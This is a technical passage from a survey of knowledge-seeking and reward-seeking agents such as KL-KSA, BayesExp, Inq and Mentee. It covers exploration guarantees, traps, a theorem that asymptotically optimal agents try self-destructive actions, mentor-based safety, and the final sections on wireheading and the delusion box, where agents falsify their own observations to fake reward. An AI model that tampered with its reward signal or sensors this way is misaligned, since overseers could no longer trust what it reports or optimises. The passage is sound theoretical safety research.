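Some condition on the horizon is necessary. Suppose an agent counts the next ten steps equally, and its horizon moves forward one step each time it acts. A single experiment would give it 1 bit of information, and nothing else would teach it anything. Running the experiment now has the same value as running it five steps from now. If the agent breaks the tie in favor of waiting, it will face the same choice at the next step and can postpone the experiment forever. Geometric discounting prevents this by making an earlier bit worth more than a later one.

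Growing horizons cause another difficulty, because an agent with only a small doubt can still expect to gain a lot of information over a long future. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure of the next 10,000 binary percepts may still expect up to about 10 bits from them if the remaining 0.1 percent of its belief predicts coin flips. The argument above therefore works only if the agent's doubts shrink faster than its horizon grows. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the agent could observe within its horizon.

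### The same argument with noise

The argument fails at the first step for a Shannon agent in a noisy environment, because the value of the agent's best plan never approaches zero if there is always another coin to flip. KL-KSA avoids this problem because its utility excludes noise it can already predict.

The expected information gain of a plan is the sum, over all candidates, of w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ). Because of the limit on total divergence, the agent expects a candidate with starting weight w(ν) to contribute at most w(ν) · (−log₂ w(ν)) bits over the agent's life. For any finite group of candidates, this total is finite, so their contributions approach zero over time. The group can be made large enough that the remaining candidates have as little total weight as one likes, and those candidates then contribute little over a fixed horizon when each step has only finitely many possible percepts.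 The value of the best plan therefore approaches zero.

To turn this into a statement about predictions, the proof has to rule out the possibility that the agent has lost faith in the true environment. Unlike in the deterministic case, bad luck can lower the weight of μ. But Bayes' rule gives

1 / w(μ | h, a, e) = ξ(e | h, a) / (w(μ | h) · μ(e | h, a))

and averaging the right side over percepts drawn from μ gives at most 1/w(μ | h). So the inverse of the weight does not grow on average. It follows that the chance of the weight ever falling to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand, and that with probability 1 it stays above some positive number.

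One of the terms in the value of any plan is w(μ | h) · KL(μ, ξ), and no plan is worth more than the best one. For every plan, taken or not,

KL(μ, ξ) ≤ V*(h) / w(μ | h)

If μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰ and the value of the best plan, V*, is a millionth of a bit, the agent's predictions for any plan diverge from the truth by at most about a thousandth of a bit. As V* approaches zero, the predictions for all plans within the horizon become correct.

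These predictions start from the agent's present situation. If two candidate environments differ only in what lies behind a door that has closed forever, no future action can distinguish them, so the agent may never learn what it would have found. Leike and Hutter's statement that knowledge-seeking agents asymptotically learn their environment perfectly must therefore refer to the part of the environment that the agent can still test.

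### How much the agent expects to learn

The limit of 20 bits depends on which environment is true, which the agent does not know. Its own expectation of how much it will learn is an average over all candidates, and this average can be at most

Σ w(ν) · (−log₂ w(ν)) = Ent(w)

This is the entropy of its starting beliefs. It is 1 bit in the lamp example and infinite under the universal prior. Tadaki (2008) proved that it is infinite for weights of the form 2^(−K) in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*. The theorem is about finite binary strings, but it also applies here because each candidate environment has a number in a list, and that number can be written as such a string.

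The proof is by contradiction. If the sum of K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) over all strings s were finite, dividing each term by a constant would give weights that total at most 1 and that a program could approximate from below. The weights 2^(−K(s)) are universal, meaning they are at least a fixed fraction of any other such weights. But the new weights equal 2^(−K(s)) times a factor proportional to K(s), which has no upper limit.

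The agent has a finite amount to learn in every possible environment, but the average over its prior is infinite. A simple prior shows how this can happen. Suppose two environments have weight 1/4 each, four have 1/16 each, 32 have 1/256 each, and so on, with each group having half the total weight of the one before. An environment in the first group leaves 2 bits to learn, one in the second leaves 4, one in the third leaves 8, and the number keeps doubling. Each group therefore adds 1 bit to the average, and there are infinitely many groups.

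An agent with an unlimited, undiscounted future may therefore be unable to rank its plans, since several could have infinite value. Leike gives two remedies, which are discounting and using a prior with finite entropy. Lattimore showed that finite entropy is sufficient. For example, weights proportional to 2^(−2K) have finite entropy and still cover every computable environment, but they are more strongly biased against complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts with a weight of around 2⁻⁴⁰, so an agent in it can learn up to about 40 bits.

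### When there is little left to learn

The value of the agent's best plan therefore approaches zero in any environment on its list, which means its curiosity can be satisfied. This holds even under the universal prior, because the limit for the environment the agent is actually in is finite even though the average is infinite.

If the value reaches zero, all actions are equally good. This can happen when the list of candidates is short, and it happened to KL-KSA in the maze after it found the dispenser. Leike notes that the choice between tied actions is arbitrary, so standing still or repeating old experiments would have been as optimal as that agent's random wandering.

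Under the universal prior, the agent usually keeps some doubt. For every future step n, the list includes an environment that behaves like μ until step n and then does something else. Its program is only a few bits longer than the program for μ, plus the bits needed to specify n. The agent can never rule out all of these environments, so some actions may always be slightly more informative than others.

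An exact maximizer prefers an action worth a billionth of a bit to one worth half as much, just as it prefers 2 bits to 1. So an agent that has learned almost everything may still work as hard to resolve its last doubts as it did its first. The theorems describe how much the agent has left to learn, but not how hard it will try to learn it.

### What "optimal" leaves open

The theorems measure success by the agent's own utility, so they do not imply that the agent is useful to anyone or that it first learns what people would most like to know. They also compare the agent with the best policy available from its present history, so opportunities it has already destroyed do not count against it.

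An agent in a bad situation can therefore satisfy the asymptotic results easily. An agent locked in a room where every percept is the same has nothing to learn, achieves the best available value of zero, and predicts the result of every available action. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau warned against thinking of knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures, because an agent with that goal might jump into such a trap. A knowledge-seeking agent instead takes into account the information it would give up by entering. The 2013 paper proves separately that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps.

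There is also no guarantee of how quickly the agent learns. Leike and Hutter cite a strong result for pure prediction: if a predictor that knows the true environment makes E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes about E plus a multiple of √E. This limits the number of errors but not their timing. An environment might return 0 until some short program halts and then return 1. A 20-bit program can run for an enormous time before halting, and no computable formula bounds that time for every program length. The agent's last surprise may therefore come just as late.

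Leike considers it likely impossible to prove a bound of the form "within this many steps, the agent is probably this close to optimal" for such a large class of environments. Bounds on performance do exist in narrower settings, mostly for agents that seek reward. One such setting is a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike reports a bound by Auer and colleagues from 2009 on regret, the reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, it grows as

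d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the number of steps that a policy needs on average to get from any state to any other. When t is 100 times larger, the bound is only about 10 times larger, so the average loss per step falls by about 90 percent.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014) describes results for more general problems. In 2012, Sunehag and Hutter proved a bound on the number of suboptimal steps an agent might take in deterministic environments, but their results for stochastic environments were only asymptotic. The Markov bound requires a finite number of states and an agent that can recover from any of them, and environments in the universal class need not meet either condition.

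Finally, the true environment has to be on the agent's list. If its weight is zero, −log₂ w(μ) is infinite and the limit on surprises disappears. Suppose that in the earlier experiment, where a percept of 1 has probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, the true probability is 1/2. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favor of H₁ by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9. The agent becomes nearly certain of H₁, then of H₂, and returns to complete uncertainty infinitely often. Each time it does, it again expects to gain 0.531 bits from the next trial, although neither hypothesis is true.

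Even a reasonable prior can give the truth zero weight. For example, an agent that spreads its belief evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives zero weight to each one. Its predictions still converge, but the total information it gains about the coin grows without limit, by about 5 bits between the thousandth flip and the millionth. The universal prior avoids this for coins with computable biases, because each such coin has a program and therefore a positive weight.

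Environments that contain other agents are harder to handle. An environment with a second knowledge-seeking agent that plans exactly may not be computable, so the universal prior over computable environments may not cover it. Leike's thesis addresses this problem for reward-seekers by constructing a larger class of environments that includes agents reasoning about one another. The exploration theorems for knowledge-seeking agents do not automatically extend to that class.

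### How closely a program can approach the ideal

No program can run these agents exactly as defined. But for agents with a finite, computable horizon, Leike and Hutter prove that a policy within any chosen margin ε of the best value is limit computable, which means a program's guesses at the policy's actions eventually settle on the correct ones. The same holds for AIXI.

Such a program can estimate the mixture by running all candidate programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it produces the required percepts. The estimate rises toward the true value. The agent's utility combines such estimates through sums, ratios and logarithms, so a program can approximate the value of every plan to any desired accuracy, given enough time.

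Choosing the exact best action is harder because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5 bits, their estimates might be 0.49 and 0.51 at one moment and 0.501 and 0.499 later, and the apparent winner can keep switching forever. A program that tolerates a small margin avoids this by keeping its current choice until another action looks clearly better.

For exact optimality, Leike and Hutter prove only that some optimal policy lies one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. A program with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, could produce guesses that settle on this policy. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the exact agents belong at a lower level, but they don't expect them to.

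Instead of normalizing the mixture, one could remove every program that stops producing output. Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least some universal computers, the resulting mixture is no longer limit computable, even before any planning begins.

The guarantee about exploration is also weaker for an agent that is only near-optimal. Once the best plan is worth less than ε, every policy is within ε of the best, so the agent may stop exploring. Its predictions for untaken actions can then diverge from the truth by up to ε / w(μ | h), according to the inequality above. If ε is 0.01 bits and the true environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, that limit is more than 10,000 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. A near-optimal agent has to reduce ε toward zero as it runs to keep the guarantee that it will learn the results of untaken actions.

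## Reward-seeking agents that borrow curiosity, and the danger of trying everything

AIXI can stop exploring while better rewards remain undiscovered, and KL-KSA explores thoroughly but ignores reward. Several theorists have combined the two in agents that seek reward most of the time and act like knowledge-seekers the rest of the time. These agents explore only so that they can later earn close to the most reward available. Exploring so thoroughly also exposes them to the dangers within their reach.

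### BayesExp

Lattimore introduced BayesExp in 2013, and Aslanides and colleagues give it in nine lines of pseudocode. The agent first calculates how much information it would expect to gain over the next effective horizon if it planned only to learn. If this amount is above a threshold εₜ, which shrinks toward zero over time, the agent follows KL-KSA's policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayesian reward-seeker's policy and checks again.

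An exploration phase lasts a full horizon because an agent that always turned back halfway would never find a reward at the end of a long corridor, like the one in the proof that AIXI stops exploring.

Lattimore proved in two parts that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. The first part covers the steps on which the agent seeks reward. On those steps no plan is expected to yield more than εₜ bits of information, so by the inequality in the previous section, the agent's predictions for every plan within the horizon diverge from the truth by at most εₜ / w(μ | h), which tends to zero. The plan that looks best for reward is therefore nearly as good as the best plan.

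The second part shows that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Every phase up to step t promised more than εₜ bits when it began. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect at most Ent(w) bits in total, so it expects fewer than Ent(w) / εₜ phases. In the true environment the limit may be larger by a factor of up to 1/w(μ), but that factor does not grow with time. The share of time spent exploring therefore vanishes if

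Hₜ(εₜ) / (εₜ · t) → 0

where Hₜ(εₜ) is the length of a phase that starts at step t.

Suppose the prior has an entropy of 1 bit, the discount factor is 0.9, and the threshold is t^(−1/4). By step 10,000 the threshold has fallen to 0.1. The agent expects at most 10 phases of up to 22 steps each, or 2.2 percent of its time. By step 1,000,000 the share is at most about 0.1 percent.

A suitable threshold exists whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its horizon never grows. Discount weights of e^(−√k)/√k also meet it, giving an agent a 95 percent horizon of about 6,000 steps at step 1,000,000. With weights of 1/k², the horizon stays many times longer than the agent's age, and a single phase would outweigh everything before it. Lattimore proved that no deterministic agent with a horizon growing in proportion to its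 age can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* adapts BayesExp to a finite list of K candidates and changes the rule for when to explore. The agent considers only plans that would earn the most reward under the mixture or some remaining candidate. It explores when a candidate's predictions about one of these plans differ clearly from the mixture's. It can therefore ignore an experiment that belongs to none of these plans, however informative the experiment would be.

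With probability 1 − δ, this agent falls short of the best value by more than ε on at most about K / (ε²(1 − γ)³) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The constants are large, so with ten candidates, a discount factor of 0.9, 95 percent confidence and ε set to 1 percent of the maximum value, the bound is about 27 billion steps.

### Inq

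BayesExp performs well only on average, because its value can drop whenever it begins another exploration phase. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this limit. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring tends to zero, but it still explores infinitely often.

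Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea in Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, and it specifies an action for each percept the agent might receive along the way. At every step, Inq considers the expeditions that could start now and those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

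ρ = min{ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · V_IG }

where V_IG is the expedition's expected information gain, measured from its starting point, and η is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that maximizes expected reward.

The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It caps the probability at 1/2 for a one-step expedition and at 1/12 for each of the two two-step expeditions that the agent considers. The second term reduces exploration as the agent has less left to learn.

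Inq draws again at every step instead of committing to finish an expedition, so it completes a two-step expedition through these draws with probability at most 1/144. For a ten-step expedition, the probability is below one in 10³⁰, although the agent may also take the same actions for other reasons. Committing to long expeditions would be faster, but the agent's value would then drop sharply infinitely many times.

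The proof again relies on a prior with finite entropy. If ρ exceeded some positive number infinitely often for an m-step expedition, Inq would complete the expedition with probability at least ρᵐ each time. Its expected information gain would then be infinite, which is impossible. The value of every expedition must therefore tend to zero, and the agent's predictions for all plans of any fixed length become correct. Its reward-seeking actions become nearly optimal, and it takes them with probability approaching 1.

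This argument requires a bounded horizon, because a growing horizon might outpace the agent's learning. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable agent can achieve this.

Their experiments used mazes like those in Aslanides's thesis. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks a candidate at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that candidate were true. When it picked a candidate whose reward lay beyond its six-step planning horizon, it moved at random, while Inq and BayesExp headed for unvisited tiles.

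### What each agent will pay for information

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example of when a reward-maximizer no longer sacrifices reward for information. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from step 0, 1/12 to it giving 1 from step 1, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

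At step 0, trying the second action once and then staying with whichever action is better has a value of 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875. This is more than the safe action's value of 0.5, so the experiment is worthwhile. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the second action will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another attempt has a value of at most 0.455. Since this is less than 0.5, the reward-maximizer never tries the second action again.

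BayesExp is more persistent. With the threshold t^(−1/4), it would return to the second action around step 26,000, when the information it expects to gain exceeds the threshold. It would try the action for 25 steps and lose 12.5 in reward if nothing had changed. KL-KSA would take the second action at every step because it learns nothing from the safe action, so it would receive no reward if the second action never gives any.

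A reward-maximizer values information only as a means to reward, and weighs it against the reward it gives up to get it. BayesExp and Inq explore on a schedule that does not depend on how much reward they lose or on whether what they learn is useful. A bit about the pattern on a wall counts as much as a bit about the location of a reward. But their exploration fades, leaving them well-informed reward-seekers. KL-KSA values information for its own sake, so no amount of reward could make it stop exploring.

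### Traps that a knowledge-seeker can foresee

An agent that explores this much needs some protection from traps. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, because by entering one it would lose the information it expects to gain elsewhere.

This protection depends on what the agent already believes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. The problem is just as hard for a knowledge-seeker. If one unmarked door leads to an archive and the other to an empty cell, and both lock behind the agent, KL-KSA has an even chance of choosing the cell, and no change to its utility function would supply the missing evidence.

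KL-KSA may also take a risk that it fully understands. Suppose a lever is equally likely to be harmless or to seal the agent in an empty cell. Pulling it would show which, and this is worth 1 bit. Other experiments provide r bits per step, for long enough that the agent can treat the supply as steady. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans are worth

Leave the lever alone: 10r

Pull the lever now: 1 + 1/2 · 0.9 · 10r = 1 + 4.5r

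The agent leaves the lever alone only while r, the information it gains from its other experiments, is above about 0.18 bits per step. Below that, it pulls the lever, even though doing so means a 50% chance of never learning anything again.

A reward-seeker that receives 1/2 per step would never pull this lever if the cell gives no reward and the lever would add none even if it were harmless. Its reason to avoid the cell lasts as long as it keeps receiving that reward, whereas a knowledge-seeker's reason weakens as it learns, because it has less left to learn outside the cell.

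### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues' 2020 theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal for reward. In it, a "context" is a set of histories, such as all those in which the latest percept was a 1, and an "event" is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed at some point.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if a context that a program can recognize keeps recurring, and each time it does, following a fixed computable policy for k steps would cause the event with probability above ε, where k and ε > 0 are also fixed. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible, which means that from some time on, the agent has no recognizable, recurring opportunity to bring it about.

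The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The same holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent under a slightly weaker definition of accessibility, in which the context must occur in a positive fraction of all steps.

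Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent is destroyed" and conclude that the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself even if it tries. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal power before it could no longer seriously harm itself. They leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition.

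The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent follows some computable policy only n times from a recognizable context that keeps recurring. A second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has followed the policy from that context n + 1 times, and then gives maximum reward forever. This environment is computable relative to the true one, and the agent's history is the same in both. In the second environment, the agent repeatedly passes up a plan that would lead to the maximum value, while its own value stays below the maximum by the No Heaven assumption. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption.

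If each attempt has at least a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005 percent. If the opportunities never stop, the agent makes infinitely many attempts, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot leave this kind of possibility untested, because some computable environment consistent with everything it has seen allows flight.

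This demand is the theorem's main limitation as a prediction about real machines, because few designers need an agent that would succeed even if the laws of physics changed tomorrow. The theorem also gives no time scale, and the attempts could be extremely rare. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's willingness to stop exploring reasonable. But that willingness comes from AIXI's prior, which might make it stop too early or too late.

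### Does the theorem reach agents that want only knowledge?

The theorem as stated does not cover KL-KSA, which treats reward as one more percept and is not asymptotically optimal for it. Replacing reward with information does not make the proof work for KL-KSA, because the proof needs an environment in which one more attempt leads to the maximum value forever. No environment on KL-KSA's list can supply information forever in this way, because the value of the agent's best plan approaches zero in all of them.

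That convergence result also leads to a similar danger. If the lever stayed within reach and the agent stayed unsure what it does, pulling it would keep a positive value, and the value of the best plan could not approach zero. So the agent must eventually pull the lever, lose access to it, or learn what it does in some other way.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal for reward must keep repeating actions whose results it has seen many times. KL-KSA has much less reason to repeat them, and it can avoid stepping off a cliff if it has learned from other evidence what a fall would do. Experiments can still endanger it when it has no safe way to learn their results.

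BayesExp and Inq face both problems. Cohen and colleagues state that these two agents and Thompson sampling try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. BayesExp and Inq explore by following the information-seeking policy, which suggests that KL-KSA's trap avoidance gives them little protection.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent should leave exploration to someone it can trust. Their agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward most of the time and sometimes hands control to a mentor, who chooses the experiments. The probability that Mentee hands over control depends on the information it expects to gain by watching, both about the environment and about the mentor's policy.

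If the horizon is bounded, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the mentor may be far from optimal, but it doesn't require Mentee to try everything.

The team tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze where each tile had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee can still enter a trap while seeking reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

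Plaut and colleagues object to asymptotic optimality as a measure of success because an agent in Hell counts as optimal. They instead compare the total rewards that the agent and a mentor would earn from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent forever. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They prove that its average loss per step and its rate of asking both tend to zero, even when some errors are permanent and there are infinitely many possible states.

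The proof assumes that the latest state contains everything relevant to the future and that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar ones. Learning can also be very slow. For states described by n numbers, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, halving the bound on average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent averse to novelty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −L is possible. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects a value of 0.9 from its usual behavior. A new scheme could raise this to 1 at most, so the agent rejects any scheme it thinks has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of leading to −100 forever.

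A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random takeovers alone put a mentor in control nearly a fifth of the time around step 1 million and about 3 percent of the time around step 1 billion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short program can recognize a kind of event, the reward-seeking policy will not cause such an event before a mentor has done so. The agent is therefore only as safe as its mentors, and the proof does not cover dangers too complicated for a short program to recognize.

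All three schemes assume an agent that seeks reward, but a mentor could still help KL-KSA by telling it about traps. If a warning raises the probability that the lever seals the agent in from 50 to 99 percent, pulling it yields only 0.08 bits of immediate information. KL-KSA will then avoid the lever even if other experiments yield as little as 0.008 bits per step, but will pull it if they yield less.

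## Whether a knowledge-seeker would deceive its own senses

An agent can degrade its own evidence by covering a camera or rewiring a sensor, and some agents have a good reason to do so. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the process that measures reward, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting loopholes in the reward function. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

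A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward to tamper with, but it has sensors that it might tamper with. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau begin with a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that it can do both by driving in circles. A more capable agent might find a more direct shortcut and change what its sensors report. The delusion box is a hypothetical device that would let it do so. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment, and can rewrite every observation before it reaches the agent.

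Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action for the inner environment, such as pressing a button. The other is a program dₜ for the box. The inner environment responds with an observation oₜ′, and the agent receives

oₜ = dₜ(oₜ′)

At first, the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can send a new one at every step. The inner environment has no access to the program, so a chess opponent, for example, plays the same moves whether or not the agent sees them correctly.

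The agent has to learn that its actions control a box. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already raised P, the agent's belief that a box exists, as high as each argument requires. A reward-seeker such as AIXI might not reach that level of belief, because it can stop exploring before it finds the best source of reward.

They compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utilities and horizons:

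| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the candidates that fit the history | Only the step exactly m steps ahead |

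All candidate environments in this paper are deterministic programs. The knowledge-seeker's utility is the Square utility, so this is an entropy-seeking agent.

### Three agents that use the box

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeker will use the box. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this plan yields 1 per step, so its value is at least P, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of r without using the box. Even if it could earn the maximum reward whenever the box does not exist, the value of leaving the box alone is at most

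P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P · (1 − r)

The agent therefore uses the box once P > 1 − P · (1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. At P = 0.7, for instance, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and not using it is worth at most 0.65. If r = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum has less to gain from using the box.

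These thresholds mark the latest point at which the agent switches. It may switch much earlier, because it can send a program to the box while still working for its ordinary reward. If the agent loses no reward by sending the program when there is no box, even a small belief that the box exists is enough to make it switch.

Statement 2 makes the same claim about the goal-seeker, whose goal refers only to observations. Suppose an agent wants to see the message "you have won" on a chess computer, and the shortest series of observations that would satisfy this goal has length n. Using the box to produce that series is worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ. If winning an actual game takes L steps, playing is worth at most 2⁻ᴸ. The agent uses the box once

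P > 2^(n − L)

With n = 3 and L = 10, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1 percent. If the real game is as quick as the false one, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat on this argument.

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeker. By the earlier limit on surprises, the agent may make about 20 errors while learning a true environment with starting weight 2⁻²⁰. It makes fewer errors if it learns only that the environment contains a box, because all environments with a box count toward that conclusion. If their combined weight is 1/8, it makes about three. The agent can then program the box to show the same observation forever and predict it perfectly.

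In this example, the box prevents at most about 17 errors over the agent's whole life. The incentive to use it is therefore strongest for an agent that knows little, since one that can already predict its surroundings gains almost nothing by blocking them out.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It also keeps its view of the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward part of its observation. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker lose that view because they replace their observations.

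### Statement 4

The first three statements concern agents that are still learning, while statement 4 concerns an "optimal" knowledge-seeker that already knows the true environment and plans with that knowledge. Its utility still depends on the original weights of all the candidates, so it resembles a teacher who knows the answer and looks for the evidence that would rule out the most alternatives for a student. Ring and Orseau claim that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

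They argue that an agent seeing a fixed picture from the box cannot rule out any environment that contains a working box, because all such environments predict the same picture. Suppose these environments have a total weight of 1/1,000 and the true environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. With the box on, the agent's score can never rise above −0.001. Without the box, the agent can use observations from the inner environment to distinguish between these environments, so its score can rise toward −0.000001.

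The statement allows occasional use. The argument also covers only programs that discard what the inner environment sends. A program that swaps 0s and 1s discards nothing, so an agent that knows about the swap could leave it running forever without learning any less.

Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave like the optimal one, and they state in their discussion that it is the only one of the four learning agents that will avoid using the box constantly. Orseau's convergence theorem gives some support for this in deterministic environments, but only for certain horizon functions.

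Even the optimal agent could postpone an experiment forever, because the horizon in this paper counts only the knowledge the agent will have exactly m steps from now. If only one experiment remains, the agent expects the same knowledge at that point whether it runs the experiment now or later, so it could keep the box on and keep waiting, as in the earlier ten-step example. Such exact ties should be rare under the universal prior, since almost any observation rules out some candidate.

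Ring and Orseau deliberately call their claims "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise describes the arguments for Statements 1 to 3 as formally written but incomplete as proofs.

Hibbard (2014) also noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Statement 4 assumes the box's programs cannot produce random output. A deterministic program can merge different observations but cannot split one into several. If it turns a four-sided die into a coin by showing 3 as 1 and 4 as 2, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the expected Square score falls from −0.25 to −0.5. Neither the Square agent nor the Shannon agent can gain from a deterministic program.

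If the box can generate its own random numbers, both agents have a reason to use it. They could replace every observation with the roll of a many-sided die and never look at the world again. Even without a box, a natural source of noise such as the detuned television could hold their attention.

### Why a filter cannot add knowledge

Orseau's intuition was that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because any knowledge it could give itself is knowledge it already has. He suggested in the interview with Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only nontrivial goal with this property.

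For KL-KSA, this intuition has a short proof in information theory. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* expresses the agent's value as the mutual information between its future sensor readings and the environment, given its actions. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is never negative, and I(X; Y) = I(Y; X).

Let ν be the unknown environment, o′ the original observation and o the version that comes out of a filter the agent understands. The information in both observations together can be added up in either order:

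I(ν; o′, o) = I(ν; o′) + I(ν; o | o′)

I(ν; o′, o) = I(ν; o) + I(ν; o′ | o)

An agent that has already seen the original learns nothing more from the filtered version, because the filter's output depends on the environment only through o′. The last term in the first line is therefore zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(ν; o) = I(ν; o′) − I(ν; o′ | o) ≤ I(ν; o′)

This is the data processing inequality. The amount subtracted is what the agent would still learn if it later saw the original. Everitt and Hutter (2016) cite the same inequality in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* as a reason to expect an agent that wants accurate beliefs to leave its signals alone.

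The earlier experiment shows how much information a filter can remove. Action A returns 1 with probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, and each hypothesis has a weight of 1/2. Suppose a box reverses each result with probability 0.2. The agent then sees a 1 with probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74 under H₁ and 0.26 under H₂. One result moves the weights only to 0.74 and 0.26, so the information gain falls from 0.531 bits to 0.173.

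| What the box does to the result of A | Shannon agent's expected score | KL-KSA's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Always reverses it | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Reverses it with probability 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.173 bits |
| Replaces it with a constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Replaces it with the roll of a fair four-sided die | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The Shannon agent is indifferent between the unchanged result and the partly reversed one, although the reversed one contains less than a third of the information. It prefers the die to every other setting. For KL-KSA, no filter, random or not, is better than leaving the result unchanged.

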